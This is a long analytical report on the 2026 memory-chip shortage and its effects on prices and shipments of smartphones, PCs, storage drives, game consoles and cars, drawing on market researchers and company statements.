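Many phone brands had signed memory supply agreements at the end of 2025, and TrendForce warned in May that they might struggle to buy as much as they had promised. By August they held 12–14 weeks of stock and demand was weakening, but they were still trying to buy the full amounts so that suppliers would give them priority in 2027.

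Selling more expensive phones was the obvious response to the shortage, but it worked badly for brands known for cheap ones. Nabila Popal, IDC's head of phone research, said buyers increasingly choose a premium brand when the price gap narrows, especially if they can pay in installments. In IDC's final count for the second quarter, Samsung's shipments grew by 8.1% and Apple's by 14.9%, while those of Xiaomi, Oppo and vivo fell by 17–26%.

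Samsung's own memory supply helped it keep phones in stock. Counterpoint thought Samsung might also accept lower profits to gain market share. Samsung's shipments were down only 5% in the third quarter, according to Omdia, but its mobile and network division lost money.

### Where buyers were hit hardest

African buyers were probably hit hardest. Omdia found that shipments to Africa fell by 39% in the third quarter, the steepest drop of any region, because makers facing higher costs cut supply there rather than pursue growth. Shipments fell by more than 20% in Latin America, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region outside Greater China. Weaker currencies pushed the price of imported phones up further. People put off replacing their phones or bought refurbished ones, and in some poorer countries they went back to basic phones.

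IDC forecasts larger falls in smartphone shipments in regions where cheap phones make up more of the market. In May it expected shipments for the year to fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa, 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, and 14% in Asia outside Japan and China, but only 6.3% in North America. Three-fifths of the phones shipped in North America in the first quarter cost more than $800, and phone companies there commonly let customers pay in installments.

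China falls in between, but its outlook is getting worse. Phone sales during the Singles' Day shopping festival in November were 22% lower than a year earlier, and IDC expects Chinese shipments to fall by 16.2% in 2027, more than the world average. Huawei did well there in 2026. Its worldwide shipments grew by 19.9% in the second quarter after it held its prices steady in China while competitors raised theirs. Counterpoint partly credits Huawei's access to Chinese-made parts.

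### Memory costs or weak demand

Other factors besides memory also depressed the smartphone market. In May, IDC added the US–Iran war to its explanation because the war had raised oil and transport costs. Counterpoint also blamed slower growth, inflation and record-low consumer confidence, according to eCommerceNews Asia. Processor prices rose too.

These other causes seem to explain only a small part of the fall. Phone demand was healthy before the shortage got bad. Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone Shipments in 2026 to See Sharpest Decline on Record* (2026) described strong 2025 holiday sales, and the market had grown for about ten quarters in a row. In February, Counterpoint forecast a 12.4% fall and IDC 12.9%, mainly because of memory. When they took the war into account in May, they lowered their forecasts by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and some of that was due to worse news about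 memory.

Prices are better evidence, because they rose as shipments fell, which is what happens when costs rise or supply shrinks. If people had simply lost interest in new phones, brands would have been discounting them to clear stock. IDC's December numbers imply that buyers will spend about $638 billion on phones in 2026, roughly 11% more than in 2025, and get 14% fewer of them. In February, IDC (2026) had expected spending to fall by 0.5%.

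Expensive memory hurts buyers of cheap phones most, but so do inflation and a falling currency. Either explanation would produce much the same gap between rich and poor countries, so the large gap is only weak evidence that memory prices are the cause.

By the summer, demand was weak, largely because higher memory costs had raised phone prices. The brands held 12–14 weeks of memory stock, which suggests that many of them had enough chips in the third quarter but too few customers at the new prices. In 2027, availability may again be the more important of the two constraints that Qualcomm had named. Counterpoint cut its forecast for that year mainly because memory makers were still not giving phones a larger share of their output.

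### Apple

In January 2026, Tim Cook warned that rising memory prices would squeeze margins on the iPhone. "We do continue to see market pricing for memory increasing significantly," he said, in a remark that IDC later quoted. Apple ships around 250 million iPhones a year, so if memory cost an extra $50 per phone, Apple would spend an extra $12.5 billion a year.

According to IDC, Apple's main protection was that it had secured the memory it needed early. Counterpoint likewise said Apple had preferential access to critical parts. The prices Apple pays are confidential, but Cook's warning about margins suggests that its contracts didn't fully protect it from higher memory prices. Still, Apple could meet demand for its phones while other brands were cutting models.

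Demand for iPhones was strong. IDC counted 55.7 million in the second quarter, a record for that time of year. Counterpoint put Apple's growth at only 3% (Counterpoint Research (2026)), against IDC's 14.9%, but it estimated that the whole market had shrunk by 11%. In the third quarter, Omdia counted 56.5 million iPhones, the same as a year earlier, while the market's volume fell by a fifth. IDC raised its forecast for iPhone shipments in 2026 from −8.1% to −5.2% in May and −1.3% in August, while lowering its forecast for all phones. Its December figures imply about 254 million iPhones for the year, roughly level with 2025.

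Much of this was due to the iPhone 17, which sold especially well in China, but some was due to the shortage itself. IDC attributed part of the record second quarter to buyers who feared that prices would soon rise, and Omdia found that sellers had stocked up on iPhones for the same reason.

In September, Apple introduced only expensive new models: the iPhone 18 Pro, the Pro Max and its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo. It put off the basic iPhone 18 until 2027 and kept selling the iPhone 17. In August, IDC had expected the folding phone to sell for more than $2,550 on average, a price at which even a very large increase in memory costs is easy to hide. It is unclear whether Apple chose this schedule because of memory, since new models take years to plan, but it meant that Apple had no new mass-market phone to price that autumn, when memory was more expensive than ever.

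Apple's strong sales in 2026 may reduce its shipments in 2027. In August, Counterpoint expected Apple's 2027 shipments to grow by 2.8%. By November, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026), Counterpoint expected them to fall by 4% because of higher prices and because many people who would have bought an iPhone in 2027 had already bought one.

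## Personal computers and storage drives

PC makers shipped about a fifth fewer machines in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, almost the same drop as in smartphones. Expensive memory was the main cause, but the drop also looked worse because many buyers had replaced their PCs early, first because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10 in October 2025 and then because they expected prices to rise. IDC's December forecast, as Gangwar reported, still has shipments falling from about 296 million in 2025 to 255 million in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the lowest total since 2005.

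### How stocks delay a price rise

Suppose a PC maker puts $50 of memory in each laptop and holds enough for three months. If the market price doubles in January, the company can keep building laptops with $50 memory until the end of March. As long as it can refill its stock, its costs follow the market about three months late. If it can't, the stock runs out and it has to pay whatever the price is by then. If that price were $160 in April, its memory cost per laptop would more than triple at once.

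By February 2026, even the largest PC makers' memory inventories were shrinking, and TrendForce expected the price of PC DRAM to more than double in one quarter.

A PC maker that bought its memory cheaply can still charge the going price for its PCs and keep the difference. The Taiwanese PC maker Acer increased its net income by 92.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and all three of its main profit margins improved, according to Lee (2026) in *Acer's 3Q26 net income hits five-year high*. Memory bought earlier is a likely reason, though selling more expensive models would also have helped.

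Transcend, which makes memory modules and drives, earned a record profit in the first nine months of 2026, but its third-quarter profit fell by 40% as shipments dropped and purchasing costs rose (Han, 2026, *Transcend Information’s 3Q26 profit falls 40%, 9M hits record*).

### ASUS

ASUS, the Taiwanese company that ranks fifth in the world by PC shipments, told customers around the turn of the year that it would raise some prices from 5 January 2026. In the letter, quoted by Windows Central, ASUS called the increase necessary "after absorbing and responding to cost pressure over an extended period." It blamed mainly DRAM and flash storage. ASUS was the first PC brand to raise prices in the new year, according to TrendForce, but Dell had already raised its prices in December. PC Gamer reported that some retailers were also charging more for other brands' laptops.

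PC executives disagreed early on about how long the shortage would last. Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, expected shortages of memory and processors to continue until at least mid-2026 (Lee and Strom, in *Memory chip shortage will last until mid-2026, says Acer CEO*). ASUS's Asia-Pacific head, Peter Chang, expected the memory shortage to last until 2027, according to Technetbook's *ASUS Memory Shortage AI Infrastructure Prices Rising DRAM NAND Prices Until 2027* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Asus warns PC shipments to fall* reported that ASUS had signed longer deals with memory suppliers and forecast a 10–15% fall in world PC shipments in 2026. IDC's latest figure for the year, a fall of 13.9%, is within that range.

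On 23 March, Jose Liao, an ASUS division head, said that PC prices in Taiwan would rise by 25–30% in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Processors contributed to the increase because Intel and AMD were short of them and favored the more expensive models. TrendForce estimated that processors and memory together made up 58% of a laptop's parts cost in the first quarter, up from 45% a year earlier. If brands and distributors kept their usual margins, retail prices could rise by nearly 40%. Shoppers and distributors in Taiwan were already buying early, and ASUS's co-chief executive Samson Hu expected the company to ship about 10% more PCs in 2026.

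ASUS also sells AI servers, so it gained from the data center boom that was raising its costs. Its first-quarter revenue was a record for that time of year, but profit fell 8% because of memory costs, according to Borecraft's *Asus posts record Q1 on AI server tailwind*. In June the company kept its laptop shipment target, citing demand from businesses (Chen, 2026, *Asus keeps 2026 notebook shipment target steady*). Mujtaba (2026) reported in *ASUS Signals That The PC Price Storm Has Passed* that the company also expected price increases to shrink to single digits by the third quarter.

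Prices kept rising after that, but more slowly. In August, Arnold Su, a vice president of ASUS India, said that memory made up nearly half the cost of a device and that prices would rise another 5–10% in the last quarter of the year (Business Standard, *Memory chips now account for nearly 50% of total device cost*, 2026).

By October, ASUS's suppliers expected its 2026 laptop shipments to be flat or down by 1.3%, according to *Asus notebook shipments hold steady as commercial PCs offset gaming decline* (Chen, 2026). This was well short of the growth Hu had expected but far better than the market. PC Gamer's *Asus thinks 'high-end brand value and high-end product mix' will help it* described how ASUS executives had counted on the company's expensive products to get it through the shortage. Business laptops, up 27%, and Chromebooks, up 9%, made up for falling sales of consumer and gaming laptops.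 Chromebooks are among the cheapest laptops, so expensive products can't fully explain why ASUS's shipments held up.

In November, co-chief executive S.Y. Hsu told investors that ASUS might no longer be able to pass on all its costs. The company was planning to cut the DRAM in some cheaper and mid-range PCs from 16 gigabytes to 8, and was working with Microsoft to make Windows run acceptably on them. Hsu expected the world market to shrink by another 10–15% in 2027. These remarks come from DoNews' *华硕拟下调中低端PC内存至8GB以稳售价* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, so the details are less certain than the rest of the ASUS story.

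### HP, Dell and Lenovo

HP told investors in February 2026 that memory had risen from 15–18% of a PC's parts cost to about 35%. If the other parts cost the same as before, memory must have become 2.5 to 3 times as expensive. Contract prices for conventional DRAM had risen by about that much since the autumn, so HP's inventory can't have protected it for long.

HP responded by charging more. It reported record revenue in August despite selling fewer PCs, and it expected this pattern to become more visible across the industry later in the year (Lee, 2026, *HP revenue hits record as PC shipments fall on rising component costs*).

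Lenovo, the largest PC maker, had prepared more openly. Its finance chief, Winston Cheng, said in November 2025 that the company was holding about 50% more memory than normal. If it usually held two months' worth, the extra would have lasted one month. That is useful when prices are doubling in a quarter, but it can't explain why Lenovo's shipments were still holding up the following summer. EMSNow's *Memory Crunch Ends PC Recovery as Global Shipments Decline for First Time* attributes this to Lenovo's purchasing scale and long relationships with suppliers, which seems more plausible.

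Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, said that same month that the company had never seen costs rise so fast. Dell sells mainly to businesses, which kept replacing old machines when consumers stopped. But Morgan Stanley downgraded its shares in late 2025, partly because Dell also sells a lot of servers, which contain far more memory than PCs do.

The table's second-quarter figures are IDC's, from *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026), and its third-quarter figures are Counterpoint's, from *메모리값 급등에 PC 출하 21% 감소…애플·에이수스는 점유율 확대* (Kwon, 2026). The two firms count differently, so the percentage changes are a better guide than the totals.

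| Company | Q2 2026, millions | Change from a year earlier | Q3 2026, millions | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 16.6 | −2.1% | 15.0 | −23% |
| HP | 13.0 | −9.0% | 10.3 | −31% |
| Dell | 9.3 | −5.0% | 7.6 | −25% |
| Apple | 6.7 | +10.1% | 5.6 | −11% |
| ASUS | 5.0 | +0.2% | 5.2 | −7% |
| All makers | 68.2 | −4.9% | 57.0 | −21% |

The three largest PC makers all lost more than the market as a whole in the third quarter, so their size gave them little protection. HP did worst. EMSNow had already pointed out that HP sells many of its PCs to consumers and mid-sized companies, the buyers who react most to higher prices. Apple had the MacBook Neo, a cheap laptop it introduced in 2026.

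### How far PC shipments really fell

IDC counted 62.7 million PCs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, down 20.1% from 78.5 million a year earlier. Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026) quotes PCMag's report that this was the worst third-quarter fall IDC has recorded. Other estimates of the fall were slightly larger. Kang's *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives Counterpoint's estimate of 21%, and IANS's *Global PC shipments declines 22.4 pc to 55.4 million units in Q3* (2026) reports a fall of 22.4%.

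The timing of purchases explains part of the change in PC shipments during 2026. Shipments rose by 3% in the first quarter, but IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) warned that much of this growth came from purchases that would otherwise have been made in later quarters. PC makers and retailers then stocked up in the second quarter to get ahead of price increases. In the third quarter they were selling off that stock, and IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) found that shipments fell by 9.1% from the previous quarter, at a time of year when they normally rise.

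Adding the two quarters together removes some of this distortion. IDC has revised its second-quarter figure to about 69 million PCs, a fall of 3.8%. The second and third quarters together total 131.7 million, down 12% from 150.2 million in the same six months of 2025.

The 2025 figures were also unusually high. Companies and households were replacing PCs that couldn't run Windows 11 before support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October, and importers were stocking up ahead of American tariffs. IDC reported at the time that shipments grew by 9.4% in the third quarter of 2025. If shipments had stayed flat in 2025, the fall in 2026 would have been about 13%.

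That calculation probably removes too much, since some of the growth in 2025 would have happened anyway. The end of Windows 10 also helped sales in 2026, because many companies had not finished moving to the newer system. Kwon reported that this business demand held up relatively well but was too small to make up for the consumers who put off buying.

So the underlying decline was probably between 10% and 15%, not 20%. That is still a severe slump, and the current quarter may be the worst. Counterpoint expects shipments to fall by 27% in the fourth quarter. IDC's December forecast for the full year implies a fall of around 30%, though in June it had expected only 20%. Windows 10 also distorts this comparison, because PC sales stayed strong through the end of 2025.

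Forecasters disagree more about 2027. IDC expects shipments to fall another 11.2%, close to Hsu's estimate, while Counterpoint expects them to stay about level. Windows 10 upgrades can't explain the fall IDC forecasts, because the buying before the deadline was over by the start of 2026. Early purchases in the first half of 2026 do make the fall look somewhat steeper.

### What buyers pay

Before the worst of the price increases, IDC's pessimistic scenario was that the average PC price would rise by 6–8% in 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*. By June, IDC expected a 17% rise, and it has also published a figure of 18.3%. It forecasts a further 15.7% rise in 2027. A PC that cost $800 in 2025 would cost about $1,090 in 2027 if its price rose in line with the average.

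With 14% fewer machines sold at prices 17–18% higher, buyers would spend about 1–2% more on PCs in 2026 than in 2025. PC makers as a group have therefore lost customers without losing revenue. In July, Ubrani and Bouchard said that brands were raising prices faster than demand was falling.

Retailers' stocks of finished PCs have delayed the increases for some shoppers. In October, IDC reported that sellers worried about holding too many machines at prices people wouldn't pay, and thought this might lead to discounts. Gangwar found laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory on sale for under $500 in early December. IDC said the holiday season might be the last chance to buy a mainstream laptop at a budget price, which makes sense if many of those machines contain memory bought months earlier.

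Apple's MacBook Neo has also held down the prices of cheap PCs. IDC expected other brands to respond with new processors, a leaner version of Windows and aggressive promotions. But these PCs leave manufacturers little margin to absorb higher costs, and the research firm Gartner has predicted that laptops under $500 will stop being viable within about two years.

IDC has repeatedly pushed back its estimate of when the shortage will ease. In June it expected no relief before the end of 2027. In July it said early 2028, and in December the second half of 2028. Even then, it expects much of the new memory to go to AI and server customers first. TechSpot reported that IDC forecasts 4% growth in PC shipments in 2028, to only about 236 million.

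### The closure of Crucial

Micron announced on 3 December 2025 that it would stop selling memory and drives under its Crucial brand, which for 29 years had supplied people who build or upgrade their own PCs. It kept shipping to shops until February 2026 and promised to honor existing warranties. Micron said it wanted to improve supply to larger customers in faster-growing markets, meaning above all data centers.

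Small PC builders could previously buy Crucial memory, which came straight from Micron, one of the three big DRAM makers. They now depend more on module makers such as Kingston, Corsair and ADATA, which have to buy most of their chips from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. The module makers pay more for chips than the largest buyers do, and they add their own margin.

These builders were already having problems before Micron's decision made them worse. Framework, an American company that sells repairable laptops, stopped selling separate memory sticks in November 2025, the month before Micron's announcement. It then raised the price of at least one of its computers every month, according to Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026). Larger companies with more buying power kept their increases smaller.

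In January, Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) warned that some smaller brands might not survive and that hobbyists might put off purchases or spend their money on something else. Early figures seemed to support this. In the second quarter, shipments by brands outside the top five fell by 10.5%, about twice as fast as the market.

Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, however, imply that shipments from brands outside the top five fell by about 16%, less than the market's 21%, so these brands gained share as a group. This is evidence against a general takeover by the biggest brands. The figures don't show much about how the smallest builders fared, because the group includes Acer and other fairly large companies, and a local shop that assembles a few hundred PCs a year hardly affects the total.

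### Solid-state drives

Burke and colleagues found a 2.4-fold rise in the retail price of a 2-terabyte solid-state drive. Most of that rise comes from the flash memory. Such a drive contains the equivalent of 32 flash chips of 512 gigabits each, which would have cost about $207 on the spot market in November 2025 and $441 a year later.

Drives for data centers led the rise in prices. In February, TrendForce expected their contract price to rise by 53–58% in one quarter, the largest increase on record, as North American cloud providers rushed to stock up. TechSpot reported an average price rise of 63% across all NAND in the second quarter.

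Retail drive prices rose less than flash contract prices. Shops and drive makers were still selling older stock, and a drive also needs a controller, a circuit board and packaging, whose costs didn't rise nearly as much.

If TrendForce is right that flash contract prices will fall during 2027, solid-state drives could get cheaper well before memory sticks do. Shop prices may fall a few months later than contract prices, because shops that have paid for expensive drives will try to sell them before lowering their prices.

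### Why hard drives sold out

A hard drive records data magnetically on spinning discs and needs only a small DRAM chip as a buffer, so the memory shortage barely affects the cost of making one. Yet before the end of January 2026, Western Digital had sold nearly all the drives it could make that year.

Because hard drives are cheap, data centers keep most of their data on them. At the end of 2025, Western Digital and Seagate, the two largest makers, were earning roughly $14–15 for each terabyte they shipped. A terabyte of flash chips alone cost about $100 on the spot market in November 2025 and about $215 a year later. Accelerators need fast memory, but companies can keep most of their training data, old model versions, generated videos and backups on slower hard drives.

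A shortage of hard drives increased demand for flash, although the usual account describes only the opposite effect, in which cloud providers turned to hard drives because flash became expensive. In September 2025, before the steepest rise in flash prices, TrendForce reported that customers were waiting more than a year for large hard drives and that some cloud providers had begun buying high-capacity solid-state drives to replace them. Those orders helped push up the price of flash, which made replacing hard drives more expensive.

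Western Digital's chief executive, Irving Tan, told investors in January 2026 that the company's seven largest customers had placed firm orders for the year. Two of them had also signed agreements for 2027, and one for 2028. Cloud customers accounted for 89% of revenue and consumers for about 5%. The company was therefore "sold out" in the sense that it had little left for new data center customers, but shoppers could still find external drives in stores.

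Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, said that week that the company had allocated all its production of large data center drives through the end of 2026. Within months, it expected to start taking orders for the first half of 2027, and several cloud providers were already discussing their needs for 2028. Such discussions are much weaker evidence of future demand than firm orders, since customers can drop their plans without penalty.

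Both companies responded by fitting more data on each disc rather than planning a large increase in the number of drives. Like the memory makers, they had cut back in the slump of 2022 and 2023 and didn't want to be left with idle factories again. Moving from 30 to 40 terabytes per drive raises total capacity by a third without any extra drives, but customers have to test each new model before they buy it in volume, so the added supply arrives slowly.

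## Game consoles

Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo all raised their console prices in 2026, at a stage when consoles normally get cheaper. The PlayStation 5 and the Xbox Series X, both released in 2020, now cost $150 and $300 more in the United States than they did at launch. The game company Valve delayed its Steam Machine, a compact living-room gaming PC, and then priced it at $1,049. Expensive memory was probably the main reason for most of these increases, but tariffs hurt Nintendo more than memory prices did until the spring of 2026.

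### Why consoles are exposed

Console makers can't reduce the memory in their machines when it gets expensive, as PC makers can by selling laptops with 8 gigabytes instead of 16, because developers write games for the exact amount of memory in the console. They have to keep buying the same parts for about seven years, whatever the price.

Consoles normally become less expensive to make over time, as parts get cheaper and factories get more efficient. A console that barely breaks even in its first year can therefore earn a profit later or sell for less. Console prices have historically dropped partway through a generation, according to BGR's *Don't Wait To Buy An Xbox Series X*. This lets makers start with a low price and earn their money from games and subscriptions.

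Suppose a company sells a console to shops for $450 and spends $460 to make it, including $80 for memory and storage. If it earns $30 on each game, one game per customer covers the $10 loss. If memory and storage then cost 2.5 times as much, the console costs $580 to make, and the company needs to sell each customer five games to recover the $130 loss. Until customers buy those games, each additional console sold increases the company's losses.

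Xbox (2026) wrote in a June price notice that consoles, unlike phones and computers, typically sell for less than they cost to make. Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said in the company's *Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026* (2026) that Nintendo looks at profitability worldwide and tries not to sell consoles at a loss. But its margin on the Switch 2, released in June 2025, was already "razor-thin" in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nintendo’s Profit Disappoints Even as Memory Prices Climb* (2026).

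The table shows the main US price changes. The PlayStation prices come from The Washington Times (2026), the Switch 2 prices from Quartz, and the new Xbox prices from Video Games Chronicle's *Microsoft is raising the price of Xbox consoles by $100-$150*.

| Console | Old price | New price | Increase | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS5 with disc drive | $549.99 | $649.99 | 18% | 2 April |
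| PS5 Digital Edition | $499.99 | $599.99 | 20% | 2 April |
| PS5 Pro | $749.99 | $899.99 | 20% | 2 April |
| Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $399.99 | $499.99 | 25% | 1 August |
| Xbox Series X with disc drive | $649.99 | $799.99 | 23% | 1 August |
| Switch 2 | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% | 1 September |

### The February report on Sony and Nintendo

On 17 February, Mochizuki reported for Bloomberg that Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation until 2028 or even 2029, and that Nintendo was thinking about raising the price of the Switch 2 in 2026. Both claims came from anonymous people familiar with the companies' thinking. Neither company responded to requests for comment.

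The claim about Nintendo proved right within three months, which makes the claim about Sony a little more credible. But the two claims may have come from different people, and even if Sony is considering a delay, it could still decide against one.

Delaying the next PlayStation would make some sense. Sony released the PlayStation 4 in 2013 and the PS5 seven years later, so the same interval would put the next console in 2027, when TrendForce expects DRAM prices to peak. Sony would then have to charge a very high price, lose a lot of money on each console or include less memory, which would limit developers for the whole generation. Waiting a year or two would help if TrendForce is right that contract prices will start falling in early 2028, but it would help much less if SK Hynix is right that the shortage will last until 2030. The higher PS5 prices don't show whether Sony plans a delay,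 because it had reason to raise them whether the next console was one year away or three.

### PlayStation

Sony's April price increase was its second in the United States in less than a year. Fox Business' *Sony to raise PlayStation 5 prices amid surge in memory chip costs* reported that Sony had cited a shortage of memory chips. But the company's statement, as quoted in Video Games Chronicle's *Confirmed*, mentions only "continued pressures in the global economic landscape." Sony was just as vague about earlier increases. It blamed "high global inflation rates" in 2022 and "a challenging economic environment" in August 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Sony hikes the PS5 price by $100, PS5 Pro by $150*.

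The evidence that memory costs caused Sony's April price increase is circumstantial. Contract prices for conventional DRAM had nearly doubled in the previous quarter. The PS5 Pro, which has a larger drive (2 terabytes), went up by $150 and the other two models by $100, as one would expect if storage costs caused the increase. But all three increases were between 18% and 20%, so Sony may have just raised the price of every model by about a fifth.

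In Japan, the price of the original PS5 models has doubled since launch, although Sony also sells a cheaper version there that works only in Japanese.

Sony may also be short of the PS5 Pro, its most expensive console. In November, the analyst Serkan Toto said the company could have done even better in the latest quarter if more had been available, according to My Nintendo News' *Nintendo not considering Switch 2 price increase* (2026).

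### Xbox

Microsoft raised Xbox prices twice in 2025, largely because of tariffs, according to Windows Central. It announced a third increase on 25 June 2026, the same day Apple raised its Mac and iPad prices because of the memory shortage, as The Next Web's *Microsoft raises Xbox console prices for the third time in 13 months* reported. This time Microsoft blamed memory and storage. The price of the Series X has risen by $300 since 2020, half from the 2025 increases and half from the 2026 one.

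Microsoft raised the prices of its 512-gigabyte models by $100 and its 1-terabyte models by $150. The $50 difference roughly matches the rise in the price of the extra storage, since half a terabyte of flash cost about $58 more on the spot market in November 2026 than a year earlier. At $50 per half terabyte, the price of a 2-terabyte console would have had to rise by about $250. Microsoft discontinued its 2-terabyte model instead. It also offered interest-free financing for up to 12 months and planned to have shops sell used consoles that players trade in.

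Xbox gave two different accounts of its costs in June. In Xbox's *Next 100 Days* (2026), a memo to employees on 10 June, its chief executive wrote that storage cost more than twice as much by February as it had the previous fall, and that the price had since doubled again, to more than four times the fall price. She wrote that memory costs had followed a broadly similar path. The public notice two weeks later put the increase for memory and storage at more than 2.5 times. The figures may differ because the memo gave the price of new orders, while the notice gave an average that included parts bought under older contracts.

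Both documents predicted that the parts would cost about five times as much by late 2027 as they had two years earlier. This is believable for DRAM even if the market price hardly rises further, because conventional DRAM already cost about 4.6 times as much by mid-2026 and Microsoft's cheaper contracts will run out. It looks too high for storage, since TrendForce expects NAND prices to fall in 2027. A company raising prices also has a reason to warn that things will get worse, because the warning will lead some customers to buy sooner.

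In the memo, the company admitted that Xbox was "currently unable to make as many consoles as players want to buy." It said decisions over the previous five years had left the business more exposed than many of its rivals. It was still committed to its next console, code-named Helix, but said it needed partners and a new business model for hardware. The memo gave no release date.

Most of Xbox's financial trouble came before memory prices rose, so the shortage can't explain it. Excluding the game publisher Activision Blizzard King, Xbox spent more than $20 billion over five years on content, its platform and hardware subsidies, while annual revenue fell by nearly half a billion dollars.

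### Steam Machine

Valve announced the Steam Machine in November 2025, as memory prices were starting to rise sharply. It had planned to give a price and a launch date within a few months. Valve then said, in a statement quoted by Which?, that the memory and storage shortages had grown so quickly that it had to reconsider both, though it still aimed to ship in the first half of 2026.

Sign-ups for Valve's Steam Machine opened on 22 June. *Valve Blames Memory Shortage for Pricier Steam Machine* lists the price as $1,049 with 512 gigabytes of storage and $1,349 with 2 terabytes, plus $79 for a controller. Valve said its original price goal was "no longer viable." The final price was $300 higher, according to GameLuster's *Valve’s Steam Machine Costs $300 More Than Its Original Target*.

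The cost of memory makes a $300 overrun plausible. The machine has 16 gigabytes of DDR5, or eight 16-gigabit chips. At contract prices, those chips would have cost about $70 in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026. The increase was smaller in June, when Valve set its price. But the machine also needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a solid-state drive, and Valve probably pays more per chip than the largest buyers do.

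Valve passed these costs on because, as tbreak explains, it doesn't subsidize the machine heavily in the hope of selling games later. The 2-terabyte Steam Machine costs about $450 more than a PS5 Pro with the same storage, though Thurrott's *Valve Says Memory Crisis is "Still Getting Worse"* describes the Steam Machine as less powerful. Sony's larger orders and its income from games probably account for much of the price gap.

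Valve allocated the first machines by lottery to stop resellers from buying them up. The first run may have been small because parts were scarce, or because Valve doubted how many people would pay $1,049.

### Switch 2

Nintendo was better prepared than Xbox. In early February, Nintendo president Shuntaro Furukawa said that long-term talks with suppliers and existing stock would keep memory prices from having a significant effect before the end of March. He also did not expect parts shortages to limit production after that. Nintendo had not yet decided whether to raise the price of its console.

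On 8 May, Nintendo announced that it would raise the price of the Switch 2. The price in Japan rose from ¥49,980 to ¥59,980 on 25 May. The American price rose by $50 in September, and the European price rose from €469.99 to €499.99. Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, said in a briefing reported in GamesBeat's *Nintendo says tariffs and memory chip prices could cost $700M* that the company passed on part of its higher costs because it expected memory prices, exchange rates and oil prices to remain a problem for years. If it had thought the higher costs were temporary, it could have kept its prices and concentrated on selling more consoles.

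Nintendo sold 2.67 million Switch 2 consoles to retailers and other customers between July and September, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Sales between April and June had also fallen, by 34%. The more likely reason for both drops is that sales were exceptionally high when the console launched in the summer of 2025. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) linked the July to September drop to the higher price, but the American increase applied only in September, and the long notice should, if anything, have encouraged Americans to buy in July and August.

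The current half-year will be a better test. Nintendo still forecasts sales of 16.5 million for the year to March 2027, so it needs to sell about 10 million between October and March. It sold 9.5 million in the same months a year earlier, at lower prices. New games may help, since Furukawa has said major releases clearly raise console sales. A remake of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* sold 5.2 million copies in its first four days in November.

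*No, Nintendo Did Not Rule Out Future Switch 2 Price Hikes* (Lilly, 2026) corrected headlines that month that suggested Nintendo had ruled out another increase. Furukawa said the company would first try to make production more efficient and then absorb whatever costs remained. It could hold its prices if costs rose moderately, but it would put a "healthy profit structure" first, according to *Nintendo eager to avoid Switch 2 price hike* (Kerr, 2026). Nintendo has enough memory to meet this year's target, but the Polish news site Telepolis.pl reported that the shortage could affect it in the year starting in April 2027.

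### Memory, tariffs and exchange rates at Nintendo

Nintendo reported that its operating margin fell from 25.9% to 15.8% in the nine months to December 2025. Much of that fall came from selling millions of new consoles, which earn far less than games. Tariffs also hurt Nintendo before memory did. The company had expected them to cost it several tens of billions of yen over the year, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo is monitoring high RAM prices and tariff impacts very closely*. Furukawa said memory had no significant effect in the October to December quarter.

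For the year to March 2027, Nintendo (2026) allowed for about ¥100 billion in extra costs from tariffs and more expensive parts, "particularly for memory." It didn't say how much was due to each. The total is about ¥5,400, or $36 at Nintendo's assumed exchange rate, for each of the 18.5 million consoles it expects to sell, including the older Switch.

The Switch 2's price increases differed by region, which suggests that exchange rates mattered too. At Nintendo's assumed exchange rates, the price rose by about $67 in Japan, $50 in the United States and $35 in Europe. The memory in each console costs the same wherever Nintendo sells it, so higher memory costs alone would have justified roughly equal increases. Nintendo buys most of its parts in dollars, so a console sold for yen is less profitable when the yen is weak. It had also set a low price in Japan to attract buyers.

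A weak yen helps Nintendo as a whole, because about 78% of its sales are outside Japan. In August, Nintendo (2026) reported that operating profit for April to June had risen by ¥85.6 billion from a year earlier, to ¥142.5 billion. About four-fifths of the increase came from exchange rates, which contributed about ¥22 billion, and refunds of American tariffs, which contributed $300 million, or about ¥48 billion. The refunds made tariffs a large one-time gain that quarter, equal to almost half of the extra costs Nintendo had allowed for over the whole year, although Fortune (2026) listed tariffs among the things that had hurt the company.

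Nintendo's results for the next quarter showed signs of pressure from memory prices. *Nintendo Reveals Earnings For Second Quarter Of 2026-27 Fiscal Year* (Theriault, 2026) reports that operating profit fell by 16% and revenue by 15%. The operating margin therefore slipped from about 16.7% to 16.5%. The margin should have risen, because Nintendo sold fewer consoles while its digital game sales grew by 36%. More expensive memory is a likely reason for the decline, though Nintendo has also been spending more on research and development.

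## Carmakers, and Tesla's plan for its own chip factory

Carmakers, like console makers, have to keep buying the same memory for years after they finish a design. The shortage raised their costs in 2026, but there is little evidence so far that it cut car production much. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded with a plan for a factory that would make the company's own processors and memory. Even on Musk's schedule, the factory won't produce chips in volume until the second half of 2028.

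### The memory in a car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers. The ones that run the windows and door locks need so little memory that it fits on the processor chip. The touchscreen and digital instruments, like a tablet, need several gigabytes of DRAM, plus flash memory for maps and apps. Driver assistance can need far more DRAM, because its computer holds the latest images from several cameras while a neural network searches them for lanes, cars and pedestrians. Systems that do more of the driving usually run larger networks.

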